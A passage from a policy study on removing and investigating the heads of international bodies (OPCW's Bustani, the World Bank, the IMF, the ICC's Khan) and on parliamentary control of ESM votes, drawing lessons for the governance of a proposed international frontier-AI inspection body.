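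Mahley made his most damaging charge the day before the vote. He said that on 5 April Bustani had privately offered to give the deputy's post to an American of Washington's choice if the United States would drop the special session. Bustani took the floor to call this slanderous, as he recalled the next day in a second *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). Either Bustani had tried to trade away the independence he was defending, or a member state had misled the Conference just before it voted. An investigator might have found out which, but the United States had already turned down Bustani's offer to let any independent body examine his record.

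### Seventeen votes and forty-eight

In March, the United States first put a motion to the Executive Council inviting Bustani to resign. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. The United States then requested a special session of the Conference, which required the support of a third of the OPCW's members.

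Bustani told foreign ministers that the United States was threatening to withhold its contribution unless he left. Its share for 2002 was 12 million euros, and it had paid half. He asked delegates whether six million was too high a price for the organisation's independence. Scott thought some governments backed the Americans because they feared the OPCW would otherwise collapse. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had also offered to pay other members' overdue contributions in return for their support, but the State Department denied this. Some members reportedly settled their debts in the days or hours before the vote so that they could take part.

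Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference must spend 24 hours looking for consensus and can then decide by a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. On 22 April, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), 48 members voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against (Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia) and 43 abstained. The 48 made up 87 per cent of the votes cast and a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

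| Rule | Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 17 of 22: would have passed | 48 of 55: passed |
| Two-thirds of those taking part, counting abstentions | 17 of 40: would have failed | 48 of 98: would have failed |
| Two-thirds of all members | 17 of 41: failed | 48 of 145: would have failed |

In both votes, the governments that voted against Bustani were a minority of those taking part, and the rule on abstentions decided whether a minority was enough. Some governments would no doubt have voted differently under another rule. But Bustani had written to foreign ministers on 2 April to explain that an abstention in the Conference would help the motion, and 43 governments still abstained. If eighteen of them had voted against the motion, it would have failed. Abstaining let a government avoid endorsing the dismissal without offending the United States.

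In the Council, Bustani was protected from a single angry member, as the UN inspectors in Iraq were. He lost that protection when the United States took the question to a larger body whose voting rule made removal easier. The two-thirds rule in the September AI draft is ambiguous and could fail to protect a director-general in a similar way.

### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from various international bodies. The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over staff complaints, but argued that a director-general was not staff and that his dismissal was a political decision, which an employment tribunal could not review.

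The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003 rejected both objections. The judges found that the director-general was an international civil servant because he received benefits under the staff rules and had the same duty of independence as the inspectors. They reasoned that ending one person's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political and the organisation's highest body makes it. They also excused Bustani from going through the internal Appeals Council first, because he would have been challenging a decision of the Conference before a body set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final ruling.

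Bustani had argued that the Conference had no power to remove him, because the Convention let it appoint a director-general and renew the term but did not mention removal. The Tribunal didn't go that far. It found that the Conference had met properly and had broad authority over the Secretariat, but objected to how the Conference had used that authority. The United States had drafted the text that governments voted on, and the only reason in it was a "lack of confidence" in the director-general. The judges held that international officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if those who appointed them had "unfettered discretion" to dismiss them. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify a dismissal, but only after the official had been able to mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

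The Tribunal set aside the Conference's decision. It awarded Bustani the pay he would have received up to 12 May 2005, less whatever the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus 5,000 euros in costs and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had asked for a million euros for the injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, so the ruling did not affect the position of his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, whom the Conference had appointed in July 2002.

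*The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* welcomes the judgment as support for the autonomy of international organisations. A *Casenote* on the case is more guarded, and points out that the head of an organisation is more than an employee. The Tribunal's reasoning fits the role of employee better. A head can lose the members' confidence without doing anything that would justify dismissing an ordinary employee, and the judgment then leaves governments with little option but to wait until the term ends.

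The award was a weak deterrent. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set Pfirter's net base salary at $142,813 if he had dependants. If Bustani's was similar, his lost salary came to over $430,000 before allowances and deductions, far less than the United States contributed in a single year. The OPCW also had to pay the award out of funds that come from all its members, including the seven that had voted to keep him.

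### Independence against accountability

Inspectors are useful only if they are willing to report powerful governments. Bob Rigg, an OPCW official who resigned over the dismissal, argued that the secretariat could not draw attention to suspected breaches unless governments respected its independence. Bustani worried that any later director-general would know that a major contributor could end the appointment without proving anything, and would take care not to annoy it. The contributor wouldn't have to give an instruction or even make a threat. The damage would also be hard to detect, because there would be no record of an inspection that nobody ordered.

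Bustani often said that he was responsible to every one of the 145 members, and Mahley reasonably answered that this amounted to being accountable to none of them. The Convention supports Mahley at least in part, since it makes the director-general responsible to the Conference and the Council. If the legal adviser was right, a director-general who ruined the inspection programme through incompetence in the first month of a term could keep the post for almost four more years, and the Council could ask for explanations but not impose a penalty.

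Bustani himself did not quite defend that result. He told delegates he had refused to resign so that all of them, and not only the most powerful, would have "the right to oust me". He contradicted this before the Tribunal, where he denied that they had any such right, but his speech to the delegates was the better argument. Under that argument, the members may remove a director-general together, but one member should not force the official out by private pressure. Mahley also wanted the decision to rest with the members. The remaining dispute is over how much the accuser should have to prove, to whom, and how many governments must agree.

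### Grounds, a hearing, a larger majority, a single term

Scott suggested three possible grounds for dismissal: corruption, disregard for the directions of the Conference or Council, and acting beyond the office's legal powers. Under a treaty with this list, "management style" would have been irrelevant. The alleged offer of the deputy's post would have mattered a great deal, because someone could have checked whether Bustani made it. But neither the list nor the Tribunal's reference to grave misconduct covers incompetence. A director-general of an AI body might repeatedly overlook alarming test results without ever breaking a rule. A treaty could add a ground such as serious and repeated failure to perform the duties of the office. That would again allow complaints about management, but the accuser would have to name the failures and show that they happened.

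Somebody impartial needs to decide whether the grounds for dismissal have been met. Bustani answered the charges in letters to foreign ministers and in two statements to the Conference, but governments received the American draft decision only on 19 April, two days before the session opened. His accusers were also among his judges. Twenty-five governments had sponsored the motion, according to the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), and sponsors supplied half of the 48 votes for dismissal. An independent panel would need weeks to consider such charges. A body could suspend its director-general in the meantime, since the OPCW managed for three months after the dismissal with Gee in charge and no permanent head. Suspension would also need a demanding vote, however, or a government that feared an inspection could use it to remove the director-general while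 the inspection was due.

A larger majority would have saved Bustani only if it were measured against more than the votes cast. The motion to remove him won 87 per cent of those votes, so even a three-quarters rule would have let it through. Requiring two-thirds of all 145 members would be too strict. It would have taken 97 votes when only 98 governments voted or abstained, so at that turnout any two of them could have blocked the removal. In a large conference, measuring the majority against all members who vote or abstain avoids both problems. In a council of fifteen that meets often, two-thirds of all members is a reasonable requirement because absences should be rare.

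A single non-renewable term would stop a director-general from courting governments for reappointment. It would not have helped Bustani in 2002, because he was already serving a term he could not renew. It would also have removed the members' chance to decline to reappoint him in 2000, which was the only lawful way to end his tenure without giving reasons. A single term would probably have to be longer than four years for the official to learn the job and use that knowledge, and a longer term makes it more important to have a workable way of removing a bad director-general.

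OPCW members put none of this into the director-general's contract. Pfirter's terms allowed him to resign on six months' notice and did not mention dismissal. According to the OPCW, the Conference gave him a second term on the same conditions in 2005, two years after the judgment.

### Inspecting the members who pay

Nobody ever established whether the United States removed Bustani because he managed poorly or because his inspections were inconvenient. If Findlay was right, it had grounds for concern about management, but it was also a country that Bustani's staff inspected. By Bustani's account, American chemical plants received a considerable number of inspections in 2001 because Washington had declared its industry three years late. A government in that position has both a good and a bad reason to want the official gone, and its vote doesn't show which one it acted on. This is the best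 argument for an independent finding of fact, which would also help the accuser. If an inquiry had upheld the charges, the United States could have removed Bustani without leaving the suspicion that it had bought the result.

In a body for frontier AI the conflict of interest would be worse, because the United States and China would probably both pay much of the budget and have most of the companies under inspection. In 2002 the United States voted to dismiss Bustani and China voted to keep him. If the November draft's two-member council had governed the organisation and recall had required consensus, China could have kept him in office whatever an inquiry found. If either member could have recalled him alone, the United States could have dismissed him in January, before anyone had written down a charge.

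Better voting rules would not have removed the financial threat. When its members voted, the OPCW had received only half of the American contribution for the year, and governments that valued its inspections had reason to fear that the rest would not be paid. An AI body that collected contributions a year or two in advance would give its members time to hear the evidence before the money ran out. But it still could not stop a powerful member from leaving altogether, which would end the inspectors' access to that member's companies and their computers.

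## Investigating the head of an organisation: the World Bank, the IMF and the International Criminal Court

Governments voted Bustani out before anyone impartial had examined the charges against him. In three other cases, governments had an investigator's report before they decided what to do about the organisation's head.

Two of the cases come from the World Bank and the IMF. Both lend to governments, and the directors on their boards cast votes weighted roughly by their countries' financial stakes. The third comes from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. The ICC's prosecutor heads the office that investigates and charges suspects, rather than the whole court, and needs much the same independence from governments as an arms inspector.

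| | World Bank, 2007 | IMF, 2021 | ICC, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Paul Wolfowitz, president | Kristalina Georgieva, managing director | Karim Khan, prosecutor |
| Allegation | Arranging his partner's promotion and pay | Pressing staff to improve China's ranking, in an earlier job at the World Bank | Sexual misconduct towards a junior employee, and retaliation |
| Investigator | Seven of the board's own members | A law firm engaged by the World Bank | The UN's internal oversight office |
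| Evidence made public | The report and many documents | The report | None officially |
| Who decided | The Bank's board | The IMF's board | The assembly of 125 member states |
| Rule for removal | Majority of weighted votes cast | Majority of weighted votes cast | 63 of the 125 states |
| Outcome | Negotiated resignation, no formal vote | Statement of confidence | Removal by secret ballot |

### Wolfowitz and the board's ad hoc group

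When Wolfowitz became president of the Bank in June 2005, his partner, Shaha Riza, already worked there. The board's ethics committee advised that she move to a job outside his control, and said the Bank could promote her to make up for the interruption to her career. In August, Wolfowitz himself told the head of human resources to offer Riza a move to the US State Department on the Bank's payroll, with a promotion, a pay rise from about $133,000 to $180,000 and generous yearly increases. An anonymous email complained about this in early 2006, but the ethics committee saw nothing in it to pursue. Press reports and the staff association revived the matter in the spring of 2007.

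The board then appointed an ad hoc group of seven of its twenty-four directors to investigate. The group questioned Wolfowitz, who came with a lawyer, and reported in May that he had broken his contract and the Bank's conflict-of-interest rules, and that the pay rise exceeded what the staff rules allowed. Wolfowitz replied that he had followed the ethics committee's advice in good faith. The committee's former chairman said it had never approved the terms.

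This dispute was awkward for the board to judge because its own committee had advised Wolfowitz. If the board had found that the advice was bad, it would have been finding fault with itself.

Under the Bank's founding treaty, the directors can remove the president without giving a reason or needing a special majority. They still preferred to negotiate with Wolfowitz, and on 17 May they announced that he would resign at the end of June. In the same statement they accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically, and attributed the mistakes to a number of people.

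### Georgieva and the Doing Business data

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2020 staff reported irregularities in its data, and the Bank hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, which the Bank published in September 2021, covered Georgieva's time as the Bank's chief executive, before she moved to the IMF. China was due to drop from 78th to 85th place in the 2018 edition, but the published edition ranked it 78th again. The Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase at the time, and WilmerHale found that Georgieva and an adviser had pressed the team to change specific data points.

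Georgieva denied improperly pressuring anyone. Her lawyer objected that WilmerHale had told her she was a witness and not a subject of the investigation, so she had not known she needed to defend herself. The firm replied that it had followed the Bank's rules.

The IMF's board had not chosen the investigator or set the questions, and the conduct had taken place at another organisation. The board questioned WilmerHale's lawyers and then Georgieva. On 11 October it announced that the information it had reviewed "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and that it had full confidence in her. She later won a second term.

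Of the three allegations, this one should worry an AI body most. A director-general who needs money from a powerful member might ask inspectors to re-examine an alarming test result for that member's model. Each change to the scoring could have a technical justification, and only the staff who made the changes would be able to say why they had made them.

### Why boards with weighted votes sought consensus

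No single government could have protected Wolfowitz or Georgieva in a formal vote, since even the United States, the largest shareholder in both institutions, held roughly a sixth of the votes. But on both boards the chair normally sums up the sense of the meeting, and directors vote formally only if one of them asks. They seldom ask, partly because a director who represents a dozen countries has to cast all their votes the same way, even when the countries disagree.

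Governments also had reason to protect the custom that the United States picked the Bank's president and the Europeans picked the IMF's managing director. European governments wanted Wolfowitz to leave, but defeating the United States in a recorded vote would have put their own claim to the IMF post at risk. The Bank was also about to ask its donors, including the United States, to refill its fund for the poorest countries. A negotiated exit let the United States choose Wolfowitz's successor, Robert Zoellick.

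The need for agreement helped to remove Wolfowitz and to keep Georgieva, but it weakened the findings in both cases. Seven of the Bank's directors had concluded that Wolfowitz broke the rules, and the full board's statement played this down so that he would leave. The IMF's directors said that the evidence against Georgieva fell short of a standard that no rule had set in advance. This let them avoid saying that WilmerHale was wrong, which would have embarrassed the Bank, or that it was right, which would have made it hard to keep her.

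Wolfowitz lost his job, so there was accountability in Bovens's sense. But a future president could not have learned from the board's statement exactly what conduct was forbidden. The ad hoc group's public report was much clearer. An AI treaty could deliberately separate the findings from the bargaining in the same way, by requiring the investigator to publish findings before the council begins to bargain and barring the council from rewriting them.

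### The Khan case: an inspector who closed the file

Khan, a British barrister, became the ICC's prosecutor in 2021. On 3 May 2024 a third party told the Independent Oversight Mechanism, the court's internal inspectorate, of an allegation that he had harassed an employee. The inspectorate reports to the member states, not to the prosecutor. The alleged victim declined to file a complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the account, according to *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the human rights federation FIDH and five other groups. The inspectorate decided that no investigation was necessary at that stage.

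The allegations became public in October. Khan denied them, as he has ever since, and asked the inspectorate to investigate. In November the inspectorate told the Bureau, a committee of 21 member states that manages business for the Assembly, that it would not object to an outside investigator, citing possible perceptions of a conflict of interest. The Assembly's president asked the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services to investigate.

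Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer who practises before the ICC, thinks the inspectorate caused the two years of trouble that followed. Its mandate made it the only body allowed to investigate elected officials and, on his reading, did not require a formal complaint. He suspects that the inspectors feared a legal challenge, because the court had never written the mandate into its internal rules. The court's bar association, then led by Khan, had published a warning about this gap in 2018. Laucci more or less admits that his explanation is a guess. His criticism of the decision itself is stronger, because the inspectors could have preserved records and spoken to other people in the office, even though they could not have made an unwilling woman testify.

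The UN investigators delivered their report in December 2025. The ICC has not published it, so its contents are known only through leaks. FIDH cites press accounts that the investigators found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact with a junior employee, and of retaliation against two others who had reported her allegations. Khan's lawyers describe an "orchestrated campaign" to punish him for seeking arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. He sought the warrants in May 2024, seventeen days after the inspectorate first heard of the allegations. FIDH found no public evidence that the staff who came forward were part of any plot.

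### Three judges and three standards of proof

The Bureau had appointed three outside judges in 2025 to advise whether the facts in the report amounted to misconduct in law. They could not look for new facts. Their opinion, delivered in March 2026, is also secret, but by all accounts they concluded that the report did not establish misconduct.

Laucci traces this result to a mismatch in standards of proof. UN investigators ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred, and UN tribunals then require "clear and convincing" evidence before anyone is punished. The ICC's employment disputes go to the same ILO tribunal that heard Bustani's case, and that tribunal requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The three judges reportedly applied this standard, the strictest of the three, to a report written to meet the weakest, and they could not question witnesses who might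 have supplied the missing evidence. On this account, the judges and the investigators could both have done their work properly. FIDH stresses that the opinion was only advisory and did not exonerate Khan.

On 1 April the Bureau voted 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to continue despite the opinion. After receiving written submissions from Khan and the complainant, it suspended him on 8 June and sent the case to the Assembly.

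The Bureau's right to do so depends on rules that the member states rewrote in December 2025, when the investigation was almost over. Laucci argues that the Bureau could depart from the judges' advice only if they had found some misconduct, serious or minor. FIDH points to a rule that lets the Bureau recommend removal even where the judges "establish no misconduct". Laucci concedes that this rule exists but thinks that higher-ranking rules override it. The wording favours FIDH, although it is odd for the Bureau to be able to disregard three judges' answer to a legal question.

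Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026), in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?*, accept that the Bureau could disagree, provided it gave the member states rigorous legal reasons. They are more troubled that the procedure changed while the case was under way. The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, forbids applying amended rules retroactively to the detriment of a person under investigation. *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2026) counters that the new rules were an improvement for everyone, and that the states adopted them before the judges began deliberating. Khan's lawyers say that the changes put him at a disadvantage. An organisation that had a complete procedure before the first complaint would have avoided these disputes.

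### Eighty-two votes

Under the Rome Statute, removing the prosecutor takes an absolute majority of all member states, which is 63 of 125. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against removal. The same rule would have kept Bustani in office, because only a third of his organisation's member states voted to remove him.

A state that has lost its vote because it is behind on its contributions also counts, in effect, against removal. According to the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening in New York on 24 July, the Assembly restored the vote without objection to all the indebted states that had asked for it, then went into closed session.

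Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had expected two votes, one by two-thirds of those voting on whether there was serious misconduct, and another on removal. NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports that a motion from Sierra Leone that would have made removal harder failed early in the day. Eighty-two states then found that Khan had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, and removed him. Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* gives the number against as 13. On those figures, the result would have passed either test, but it would have been two votes short of the two-thirds of all member states needed to remove a judge, which also requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the other judges.

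Khan did not speak to the Assembly. JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reports his lawyer's claim that the Assembly had excluded him from the session and had not let him make submissions. US sanctions would in any case have kept him out of New York, according to Laucci. The United Nations transcript records the Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, saying in closing that the states had considered his written submissions to the judges and the Bureau, and had fully respected his rights. He had much more opportunity to defend himself than Bustani did. But Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had warned beforehand that a defence heard only by the Bureau would reach just 21 of the 125 governments that had to decide, and a video link would have been a simple remedy.

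At the World Bank and the IMF, outsiders could read the evidence, but the verdict was evasive. The verdict at the ICC was clear, but outsiders could not check it because no evidence or reasons were published. Secrecy protects a complainant's privacy, but a public summary without names or intimate details would have protected most of that privacy too.

In late 2026 the court's two deputy prosecutors are running the office. Quell (2026), in *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor*, reports that Khan intends to challenge the decision by every legal means. He cannot appeal as such, but he can try the ILO tribunal. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that the tribunal's jurisdiction covers a political decision about an elected official. However, the tribunal accepted Bustani's case despite a similar objection, and its strict standard of proof might help Khan. Prospect thinks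 a challenge is unlikely to succeed. The Russian news site Life.ru, in *В МУС начали искать замену уволенному из-за секс-скандала прокурору Хану* (2026), gives a timetable for replacing him, with applications from 31 October 2026 and an election in December 2027. If that is right, the office will by then have gone more than two and a half years without an active elected head.

### Suspension during an inquiry

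Wolfowitz and Georgieva both stayed in office during their inquiries. This mattered less because Wolfowitz's lasted only weeks and Georgieva's concerned a former employer. Khan's case took almost 27 months from the first report to the vote, more than half of the four-year term in MIRI's drafts. He remained in charge until he chose to take leave in May 2025, about six months after the Assembly's president had sought an outside investigator. Until then, any of his staff whom the investigators wanted to interview still worked for him.

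Under the new ICC rules, the Bureau can suspend a prosecutor if the allegations are serious enough. The prosecutor keeps full pay, and the suspension does not count as a penalty. These terms are sensible because a government that wants to remove an official permanently gains less from a paid suspension than from a dismissal, but it could still use a suspension to delay an inspection.

A deputy who takes over with full powers removes much of that incentive. The ICC's two deputies kept its investigations going, including the one into the war in Gaza. In an AI body, the deputy would need authority to issue emergency orders as soon as they take over, and should probably not come from the country that asked for the suspension. If both members of a two-member council had to agree to the suspension, a member protecting the official could block it, leaving the official in office with access to every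 witness and log.

### Whom the inspector reports to

At the time of the Wolfowitz affair, the World Bank had a large department for investigating fraud and misconduct, and its director reported to Wolfowitz. This arrangement works well enough against a corrupt contractor or a junior manager, because the head of the organisation can give investigators access and act at once on what they find. But they cannot credibly investigate the person who sets their budget and decides their promotions, so the board's own members had to investigate Wolfowitz, though they had no particular training for the task.

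If the inspector reports to the council, the chief official cannot order the inspector to drop a case. The ICC's inspectorate was meant to have this protection. The prosecutor could not order it to drop the case about him, and there is no sign that he tried, but it dropped the case anyway. Independence allows inspectors to act but does not oblige them to, and a small office may find reasons to delay investigating a famous barrister. A treaty should therefore require the inspector to open a file on any credible report about the chief official, even if nobody has signed a complaint, and to explain any refusal in writing to somebody outside the secretariat. It should also name a substitute investigator in advance, for cases where the inspector has a conflict of interest, and require that the substitute be told which standard of proof the final decision will use.

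The UN's oversight office, which investigated Khan, combines the two arrangements. The Secretary-General appoints its head with the General Assembly's approval. The head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can dismiss him or her only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. The inspectors work inside the secretariat, where they can observe its work directly, and their head cannot seek reappointment. This would suit an AI body better than either pure form, unless the council could block the inspector's appointment indefinitely, as a two-member council could.

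MIRI's November draft has no such inspector, so American and Chinese officials would probably do the job informally for their own governments.

### Staff who complain

FIDH notes that the ICC prosecutor decides whether employees of the prosecutor's office have committed misconduct and what the penalty should be. This gives employees a good reason not to accuse the prosecutor. While a complaint is open, and for some years afterwards, somebody other than the chief official should decide on the complainant's contract, postings and discipline. The same should apply to witnesses, since two of the alleged acts of retaliation in the Khan case were against colleagues who had passed on what the woman told them.

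Threats can also come from outside. According to press reports cited by FIDH, private intelligence firms in London spent months gathering personal information on the complainant and her family, apparently looking for links to Israel, and reportedly found none. The complainant told CNN, according to Prospect, that she had hesitated because she feared damaging the court's work. Inspectors at an AI body may hesitate for the same reason if they believe that the body is preventing a catastrophe and that a scandal could destroy it.

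Anonymity helps, but it can also hinder an investigation. Before a judicial election in late 2026, the ICC's inspectorate said it could not look into certain complaints about two candidates without revealing who had made them. Associated Press' *The ICC came up short in vetting judicial candidates, AP reporting finds* describes how a reporter then spoke to 13 people who had worked or dealt professionally with one of the candidates. Four said they had experienced similar behaviour, and no investigator had contacted any of the 13. An accused person has to know the substance of a charge to answer it, but investigators can often look for other witnesses first and may not need the original complainant.

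For an AI inspector, the evidence would often be a test log rather than a personal experience. A log is easier to corroborate because its contents are the same whoever reports it, but only if the chief official cannot alter it and the investigator has clearance to read it. Few people may have seen a given log, so a complaint could reveal who made it. If the inspector routinely kept copies of every log from the start, an investigation could begin without anyone having to hand over a file.

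Punishing the official does not settle what the organisation owes the complainant. The ILO tribunal treats a harassment claim and a disciplinary case as separate matters, and an organisation that decides only the disciplinary case has failed in its duty to the complainant. In June 2026 FIDH could find no public sign that the ICC had assigned the harassment claim to anyone. Similarly, a scientist whom a director-general had moved to another job for refusing to change a test result could still be in that job after the director-general had gone. The treaty should let that scientist bring a claim against the organisation, before a tribunal that can order reinstatement, whatever the council decides about the director-general.

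## Binding a government's vote to its parliament: the European Stability Mechanism

The treaties under which governments voted on Bustani and Khan did not require them to consult their parliaments. A parliament can still bind its government's vote in an international council by giving it an instruction, called a mandate. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has an unusually strict mandate over the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which the euro countries set up in 2012 to lend to members in severe financial trouble. Germany's share of the capital was about €190 billion, so the Bundestag had good reason to want a say before Germany paid.

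### Who can block a loan

The ESM's members are the twenty-one countries that use the euro. Their finance ministers form a Board of Governors, and each minister appoints an expert to a Board of Directors, which handles more routine business. Each country's votes are proportional to its share of the ESM's capital, so Germany has 26.5 per cent of the votes and Malta has 0.09 per cent.

Under the founding treaty of the European Stability Mechanism (2012), the governors, who are government ministers, need "mutual agreement" to grant a loan, set its conditions, change the fund's capital or add new kinds of assistance. Everyone who votes must vote in favour, but an abstention does not stop the decision. The drafters called this unanimity, though it works like consensus. Staying away does not stop a decision either, because a meeting needs only two-thirds of the members with two-thirds of the votes,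 and even Germany, the largest member, has too few votes to prevent a quorum alone. A government that wants to stop a loan by itself has to attend and vote no.

There is an exception for emergencies. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, 85 per cent of the votes cast is enough to grant or carry out a loan. Because these two institutions decide whether there is an emergency, and neither has a vote in the ESM, governments cannot declare one just to outvote another member. The procedure does not apply to changes in the fund's capital, and the ESM must set money aside to cover the extra risk.

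The table shows who could block each kind of decision alone at current shares, if every member votes.

| Decision | Rule | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a loan | Mutual agreement | Any member |
| Granting a loan in an emergency | 85 per cent of votes cast | Germany, France or Italy |
| Appointing or dismissing the managing director | 80 per cent of votes cast | Germany |
| Calling in capital to make up losses | Simple majority of the Board of Directors | Nobody |
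| Calling in capital to avoid a default | Managing director decides | Nobody |

In an emergency, eighteen of the twenty-one governments lose their veto. Even if Malta's parliament ordered its minister to vote against a loan and the minister obeyed, the loan could still go ahead. A mandate lets a parliament control its government's vote, but this gives it control over the decision only if the government has a veto. Under MIRI's September draft, no parliament would have that control, because the fifteen-member council decides most matters by majority. Under the November draft, which has a two-member council, both legislatures could have it, at least formally.

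### What happens when parliament is silent

Germany's *ESM-Finanzierungsgesetz* (2012), the act that governs its participation, closely fits these voting rules. On decisions that affect the Bundestag's overall responsibility for the budget, the German representative may vote in favour or abstain only after the full Bundestag has approved the proposal. Without that approval, the representative must attend and vote no. If the act had only forbidden a vote in favour, a minister could have let a loan through by abstaining and then told the Bundestag that he had not supported it.

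The full Bundestag decides whether to grant a loan in principle, whether to accept the final terms and whether to change the size of the fund. In April 2013, for example, the government needed its approval before voting for a loan to Cyprus. The budget committee decides lesser matters, such as changes to a loan's conditions, and gives an opinion on individual instalments. The full Bundestag can take over the committee's powers at any time by simple majority. A quarter of the committee's members, with the support of two party groups, can also require the finance minister to come and explain, so the opposition can ask questions without the government's permission.

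Calliess (2012), in *Kein Geld ohne Parlament*, concludes that the ESM cannot take decisions against the Bundestag's will. This is true of loans, even emergency ones, because Germany holds more than 15 per cent of the votes, but it is not quite true of capital. If the ESM is about to default, its managing director can demand unpaid capital from every member, and they must pay within seven days. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this in its ruling on the ESM treaty, *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), because the Bundestag would already have approved each loan that could lead to such a demand. The court had a weaker answer for losses on the fund's other activities, such as its investments, where the Bundestag can influence only the general guidelines. It relied on the government's assessment that such losses were unlikely.

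Denmark, which does not use the euro and is not in the ESM, has given its ministers mandates for European meetings since the 1970s. Before an important meeting, the minister presents a negotiating position to the parliament's committee on European affairs, which Bovens cites for its practice of questioning ministers beforehand. The minister can go ahead unless parties with a majority of the seats object, whereas a German minister has to vote no if parliament does nothing.

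The Danish method is quicker and leaves more room to bargain, since the minister can ask the committee to approve a range of outcomes and return to it if the talks move outside that range. The method depends more on political convention than on law. Danish governments follow it partly because they seldom have a majority of their own, and a minister who ignored the committee could soon face a vote of no confidence. But European ministers decide many questions by weighted majority, so Denmark can be outvoted even when its minister does exactly what the committee approved.

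### Nine members for the whole Bundestag

In October 2011, when the rescue fund was still a temporary predecessor of the ESM, the Bundestag tried to give its mandate faster and more secretly. Under a new law, nine members of the budget committee would decide for the whole house whenever a measure was particularly urgent or confidential. The house had 620 members at the time, according to DW's *Debt crisis and democracy* (2012). The law presumed urgency or confidentiality for several types of measure meant to stop a crisis from spreading. For most other measures, the government could claim urgency or confidentiality, but a majority of the nine could disagree and send the matter back to the full house.

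Two Bundestag members who were not on the nine-member committee sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the committee's powers the day after its election. In February 2012 the court struck down most of the scheme. It held in *2 BvE 8/11* (2012) that every member represents the whole people and has equal status. Parliament may exclude members from major budget decisions only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and only in proportion to the need. Parliament's ability to function is such an interest, so the ruling left some room for small committees.

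The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application in Organstreit proceedings regarding the Bundestag’s right of participation/EFSF successful* (2012) summarises the reasoning, which treats urgency and secrecy separately. The court found that urgency did not justify any of the nine-member committee's powers. Nine people are easier to convene than the whole Bundestag, but they had no deputies, so a few absences might have left them unable to decide. The judges also noted that every rescue measure required long preparation by the country asking for help and by the fund.

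The judges found that the need for secrecy justified using the committee for only one measure, buying a government's bonds from investors who already held them. If traders learned that the fund was planning a purchase, the plan would probably fail, so the deliberation had to be secret. The judges did not accept that other crisis measures were confidential as a general rule.

The judges added two conditions. First, a small committee had to reflect the parties' strength in the full Bundestag, which the nine-member committee did not. Second, the government could withhold information from other members only while the reason for secrecy lasted. Once it ended, the government had to tell the whole Bundestag, without being asked, that the committee had acted and why. The later ESM act keeps a special committee only for bond purchases, and the government must give reasons for using it.

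### Secrecy that stops at the parliament's door

A parliament that must approve a decision also needs to be properly informed about it. In June 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a complaint by the Green party's parliamentary group that the government had not properly informed the Bundestag about the ESM (*Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”*, 2012).

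The ESM treaty itself posed a bigger problem. It makes the fund's documents inviolable, binds everyone who works for the fund to professional secrecy and gives officials immunity for their official acts. It has no general exception for parliaments. More than eleven thousand people joined constitutional complaints, and in September 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether Germany could ratify the treaty.

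The judges thought the secrecy rules were probably meant to keep information from outsiders such as traders. Parliaments answer to their citizens for the money, so they are not outsiders. But this was only one possible reading, and other member governments, with different constitutions and different arrangements for keeping parliamentary secrets, might not share it. The court therefore let Germany ratify only if it secured two assurances under international law. Germany's liability could not rise above its €190 billion share without its representative's consent, and the secrecy rules could not prevent full information to both houses of parliament. The members issued a joint declaration to that effect later that month. (The ruling was provisional, but the court's final judgment in 2014 also let the treaty stand.)

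Germany's size helped it get these assurances, because the treaty could not take effect until countries with 90 per cent of the capital had ratified it, and Germany alone had 27 per cent. Malta's parliament could have asked for the same assurances, but the other countries could have started without Malta. Any parliament has the most bargaining power before ratification, so a legislature that expects to approve AI orders on secret evidence should settle its access to that evidence then.

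The court also considered whether Germany could lose the vote that the Bundestag controls. A member that misses a payment to the ESM loses all its votes until it pays, and the others recalculate the majorities without it. The judges accepted this rule because Germany could avoid this by keeping enough money ready to pay on time, even if it had to pay a demand it thought unjustified and dispute it afterwards. They also required that the finance minister and the German director be accountable to the Bundestag. The treaty allows this, since every government can replace its director at any time.

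### The managing director and the auditors

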